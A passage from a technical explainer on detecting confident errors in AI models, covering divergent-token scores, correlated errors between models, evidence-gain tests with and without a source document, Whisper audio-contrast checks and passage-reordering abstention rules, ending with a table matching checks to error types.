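Across eight models and four sets of mathematics problems, the first version had an average ECE of 13.0% and the second 13.2%. Three standard scores computed from the full output had average ECEs between 32.7% and 42.4%. These figures need caution because, as noted earlier, the full-output ECEs appear to come from samples with about equal numbers of right and wrong outputs. On such a sample, a constant score of 0.50 would have an ECE of 0.

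The AUROC figures are better evidence, averaging 0.753 for the count alone and 0.808 for the version that also uses token probabilities, compared with 0.727–0.738 for the three standard scores. The improvement may partly reflect output length, since a longer solution has more positions where two models can diverge. The main comparison has no length-only baseline to test this.

The method also works on closed models, because two small open models can be compared on the closed model's text. Li and colleagues tested this on outputs in which DeepSeek-V3.2 stated its confidence in words. Replacing the stated confidence with the count reduced average ECE from 32.1–40.2% to 13.7–16.3%, depending on how the prompt asked for confidence. But it often made the ranking worse. On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, AUROC fell from 0.855 to 0.671 with one prompt. Combining the count with the stated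 confidence kept AUROC about the same and still lowered ECE, so the combination is better for finding errors.

The method requires one extra pass of a small model over the finished text, or two for a closed model. It also needs a separate threshold for each model family, which took 100 problems to set in the main tests. All the tests were on mathematics, so it is unclear how well the count would work for factual questions. If both models learned the same false fact, their predictions may not diverge at all.

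### How often models share errors

Models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement gives false reassurance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. The average was 60% across 71 models on one leaderboard, where choosing randomly among the wrong options would give 33%. It was 42% across 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options and random choice would give 13%.

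Models from the same company agreed on more errors. More accurate models did too, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. A stronger checker may therefore be more accurate, but its errors may be less independent of those made by the model it checks.

Ding found similar overlap between GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on GPQA Diamond. When both models were wrong, they chose the same option 50–71% of the time. The expected rate, based on how often each model chose each wrong option, was 27–38%. Each comparison involved only 12 to 15 questions, and the result for Claude Opus 4.7 was not statistically significant.

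These percentages cover only questions that both models get wrong, so they are not the share of the first model's errors that a second model would miss. Suppose a second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets confidently wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those. It would then repeat 30% of the first model's confident errors.

The overlap can also be much smaller. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6%. Their questions had free-form answers, which allow more wrong answers than four-option multiple choice.

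The choice of second model also matters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of answers from four pairs of models on GPQA Diamond. In comparisons where at least one answer was wrong, both models gave the same wrong answer 2.1% to 46.5% of the time, depending on the pair. Anyone planning to use a second model can first measure this overlap on graded questions.

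### Removing the evidence

If an answer should rest on a document, one can test whether it does by scoring it twice, with the document in the prompt and without it. The difference in code length is:

evidence gain = log₂ P(answer | question, document) − log₂ P(answer | question)

This has the same form as Holtzman and colleagues' correction for common wordings, but their second prompt leaves out the question instead of the document.

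Suppose a model answers questions about a company from its annual report:

| Answer | Probability with report | Probability without | Evidence gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct revenue figure | 0.90 (0.15 bits) | 0.002 (8.97 bits) | 8.81 bits |
| Revenue figure from the wrong year | 0.85 (0.23 bits) | 0.001 (9.97 bits) | 9.73 bits |
| Popular story about the founder, not in the report | 0.92 (0.12 bits) | 0.88 (0.18 bits) | 0.06 bits |
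| Popular story that the report contradicts | 0.60 (0.74 bits) | 0.95 (0.07 bits) | −0.66 bits |

A likelihood threshold of 0.80 would accept the first three answers, including the story missing from the report, which has the highest score. That story's evidence gain is close to 0, so the model would have given almost the same answer without the report. The negative gain in the last row means the report made that answer less likely.

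The figure from the wrong year has the largest gain because the model took it from the report. The test can show that an answer depends on the evidence, but not that the model used the evidence correctly. A gain near 0 doesn't prove an error either, since the model may give a fact in the document a high probability even without the document.

The test requires an extra scoring pass but doesn't generate new text, and it needs probabilities for an answer that the user supplies. Likelihood is so sensitive to the prompt that deleting the document can change the score for reasons unrelated to the document's content. A fairer comparison would replace the document with an unrelated one of similar length and keep the instructions the same.

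### Whisper without the audio

Whisper's built-in thresholds can accept a phrase that nobody spoke because its words are likely. *Residual Stream Contrast* tests whether a transcript depends on the recording. It runs the transcript through Whisper's decoder twice, once with the real audio and once with empty audio, and compares the decoder's internal activations rather than the two likelihoods. If the activations barely change, the transcript probably did not depend on the recording.

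On a strictly selected subset of 325 examples, this score had an AUROC of 0.948, the best of any single detector in the test. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine transcripts, it caught 82.2% of the invented ones. The larger comparison with average log-probability is the better guide to its advantage. There, its AUROC was slightly higher, and it caught 18.6 percentage points more of the invented transcripts at the same false-alarm rate.

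The method needs no training but requires access to the model's internals. It is also poorly suited to finding misheard words, because a transcript can depend strongly on the audio and still be wrong.

### Reordering the evidence

Another test is to change the order of the evidence. *Predictable Compression Failures* (Chlon, Karim and Awada, 2026; presented at ICML) studies decisions such as whether a set of passages supports a claim. The order of the passages should not affect the verdict. If it does, the model may not have enough evidence to answer reliably.

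The latest version of the paper limits its claims to yes-or-no outcomes that can be checked, for example by a database, a software test or a calibrated verifier. It does not cover open-ended text without such a check.

For each ordering, the method reads the probability q that the model gives to the correct outcome. It then compares two amounts of information, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL):

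measured budget = average of KL(reference ‖ q) over the orderings

required budget = KL(target reliability ‖ lowest q)

The reference is the checker's probability that the outcome is correct. The system answers if the measured budget is at least the required budget. The paper's example uses a 95% reliability target and a measured budget of 2.89 bits. If the lowest q is 0.10, the required budget is 2.88 bits, so the system answers. If the lowest q is 0.02, the required budget is 5.08 bits, so it abstains.

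Chlon and colleagues tested the rule on 528 held-out questions with a fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and six orderings per question. The system abstained on 24.1% of them. The paper gives a hallucination rate of 0.0–0.7% for the rest, based on the yes-or-no check. Task accuracy, measured separately, was 80.5%.

This test used the answer key as the reference, so it doesn't show that the rule can find errors when the correct answer is unknown. With an answer key, the measured budget is the average code length of the correct outcome, which is large when the model assigns that outcome a low probability. If q were 0.50 in every ordering, the measured budget would be 1.00 bit and the required budget 0.71 bits, so the system would answer. If q were 0.99 in every ordering, the measured budget would be 0.01 bits and the required budget 0.06 bits, so it would abstain. As written, the rule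 is a better test of sensitivity to order than of confidence.

A separate experiment gives clearer evidence that the passages themselves matter. Chlon and colleagues kept the prompt at four passages and varied how many of them supported the answer. Increasing the number of supporting passages from zero to three lowered the hallucination rate by 17.6 percentage points and raised the share of questions answered by 37.5 points.

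### Matching the check to the error

The table assumes that the error already has a high likelihood score. "Can reveal" means that the check may expose the error, not that it always will.

| Confident error | Checks that can reveal it | Checks likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake caused by the prompt's wording or option order | Rewording the prompt, shuffling the options | Resampling with the same prompt |
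| Mistake that one model repeats but others do not make | Comparing answers from other models | Semantic entropy |
| Misconception common in training text | Looking up a reliable source | Semantic entropy, self-verification, models trained on similar text |
| Faulty reasoning followed by a copied answer | Sampling complete new solutions, counting divergent tokens | Answer-token probability |
| Answer from memory that should have come from a document | Scoring with and without the document | Resampling with the same prompt |
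| Misread document | Another model reading the same document, reordering its passages | Scoring with and without the document |
| Invented transcript of silence or noise | Comparing activations with and without the audio | Average log-probability |
| Misheard word | Another speech model | Comparing activations with and without the audio |
| Repetition loop | Gzip ratio | Average log-probability |
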